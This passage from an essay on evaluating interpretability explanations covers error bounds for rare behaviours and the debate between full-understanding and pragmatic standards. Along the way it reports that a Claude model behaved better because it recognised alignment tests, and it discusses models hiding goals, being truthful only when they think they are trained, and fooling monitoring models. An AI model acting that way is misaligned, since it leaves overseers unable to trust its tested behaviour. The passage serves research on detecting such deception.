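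**Average performance is as stated.** Suppose the claim is that a model is at least 95% accurate and the explanation implies 97%. The rare residual is tolerable because it can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The broad residual is tolerable if, among the inputs the explanation gets right, the correct answer leads by 1 logit or less on under 2%. Loss recovered can support a claim about average loss if researchers report the loss gap as well as the percentage. A compact proof or an estimate with a known error can support a claim about accuracy. But this kind of claim hardly requires an explanation, because testing the model on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation is more useful for predicting what will happen when the inputs change.

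**A behaviour is rarer than a stated rate.** If the limit is one in a million, the rare residual is no longer tolerable, because it is active on one input in 10,000 and could cause the behaviour on all of them. It becomes tolerable if someone shows that it causes the behaviour on well under 1% of those inputs. If the explanation makes it possible to generate such inputs, about 300 tests without a failure would support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, provided the generated inputs are representative of those that occur naturally. Supporting the one-in-a-million limit directly with random inputs would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

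The broad residual can be tolerable here despite its size. If the explained part keeps the bad output more than 1 logit behind on all but one input in 10 million, the behaviour occurs at most that often.

None of the percentage scores can express a claim about a rare behaviour, because they are built from averages, which barely change when an explanation misses the behaviour. A mechanistic estimate of the behaviour's probability can, but it has to outperform random sampling. Sampling $N$ inputs estimates a small probability $p$ with a typical error of $\sqrt{p/N}$, which is smaller than $p$ only if $N$ is greater than $1/p$. An estimator that only matched sampling would therefore need the compute of more than a billion runs to give a useful estimate for a one-in-a-billion behaviour. In the discussion of surprise accounting, Hilton said that ARC was considering other objectives for such events.

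An estimate of this kind must also assume something about how the unexplained parts interact. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces that are individually simple and can't "conspire" with each other. The behaviour must also be defined correctly. ARC imagines using other AI models to label outputs as catastrophic, but warns that a smarter model might fool them, in which case even a perfect estimate would measure the wrong quantity.

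If the claim is that **a behaviour never occurs**, the rare residual is not tolerable at any frequency above zero, but the broad residual is tolerable if the forbidden output's logit is always more than 1 below the highest. Only a worst-case bound can express this claim, and the ways to get one are a compact proof, verification software or checking every input.

Somani argues in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that such guarantees are realistic only for a precisely defined set of inputs. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, he notes, but one can prove that particular routines in it handle memory safely. Similarly, one might prove that a circuit in a language model can't bypass a safeguard unless a certain feature is active. This guarantee wouldn't cover a trigger outside the chosen set of inputs.

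### Whether a universal score is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a single standard of full understanding or to judge explanations by what people can do with them.

Researchers need a common standard to settle some disagreements about explanations. For example, two teams explained the same kind of network, trained on group operations, in ways that can't both be right. *Evaluating Explanations* cites this case to show that, without systematic criteria, researchers may have to suspend judgement or rely on personal preference.

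Leo Gao, first author of the GPT-4 study, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He concedes that the goal has no watertight definition, but points out that general intelligence is also hard to define and AI capabilities have still advanced quickly. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so methods can improve a lot before flaws in the measures become the main problem. Recent circuits use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as choosing between Mary and John, for which the GPT-2 circuit used 26 whole heads of 64 channels each. However, the smaller circuits come from models trained to be sparse, so the comparison is less direct.

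Gao gives two main reasons for wanting full understanding. First, it makes it easier to work out what a model is doing when its outward behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when it might be hiding its goals. Second, future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *Returning to ARC* (2026), on becoming ARC's executive director. If we knew why a model is accurate in training, we might be able to predict that it will be less accurate elsewhere, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. But he thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to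 12 months, because ARC is making a specific, falsifiable bet, which is an advantage of a strict standard.

The Google DeepMind team that tested SAEs on harmful intent takes the opposing view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and writes that it would have learned faster by measuring progress on concrete tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but the team doesn't know what a lower but non-zero error means or how low the error needs to be.

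Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important about the model from an explanation that covered only a tiny part of it.

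Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to make this kind of usefulness a core criterion for the field. They ask how precisely research specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works, including whether the action beats simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They still see a place for exploratory work with no immediate use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more philosophical reason to doubt that one score could suit everyone. Crude steering needs less precision than a safety guarantee, and even how to measure precision depends on the interpreter's goals.

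DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges a weakness of judging by usefulness: researchers can optimize too hard for the chosen task. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly state they are about to lie. The paper recommends regularly looking for ways the task could differ from the real goal, and also suggests testing an explanation by its predictions. These are good precautions, but people can only design tasks for problems they have thought of.

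Full understanding has a related difficulty. A commenter on Gao's post argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and considered this unattainable. Someone who settles for a robust but not certain answer is close to the pragmatic position.

The DeepMind team is right that an SAE's error means little by itself, but it becomes informative given a claim and a bound on how the error could affect that claim. Even the Alignment Research Center's standard requires choosing a question. Its full understanding of the 10-parameter network, for example, explains why that network is accurate on normally distributed numbers. The same standard can apply to any network, but meeting it for average accuracy doesn't show whether some other behaviour ever occurs. Success on a realistic task is probably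 the better test of an explanation when the problem is already known, but a claim that a behaviour is extremely rare or never happens also requires a bound on what the residual could do.
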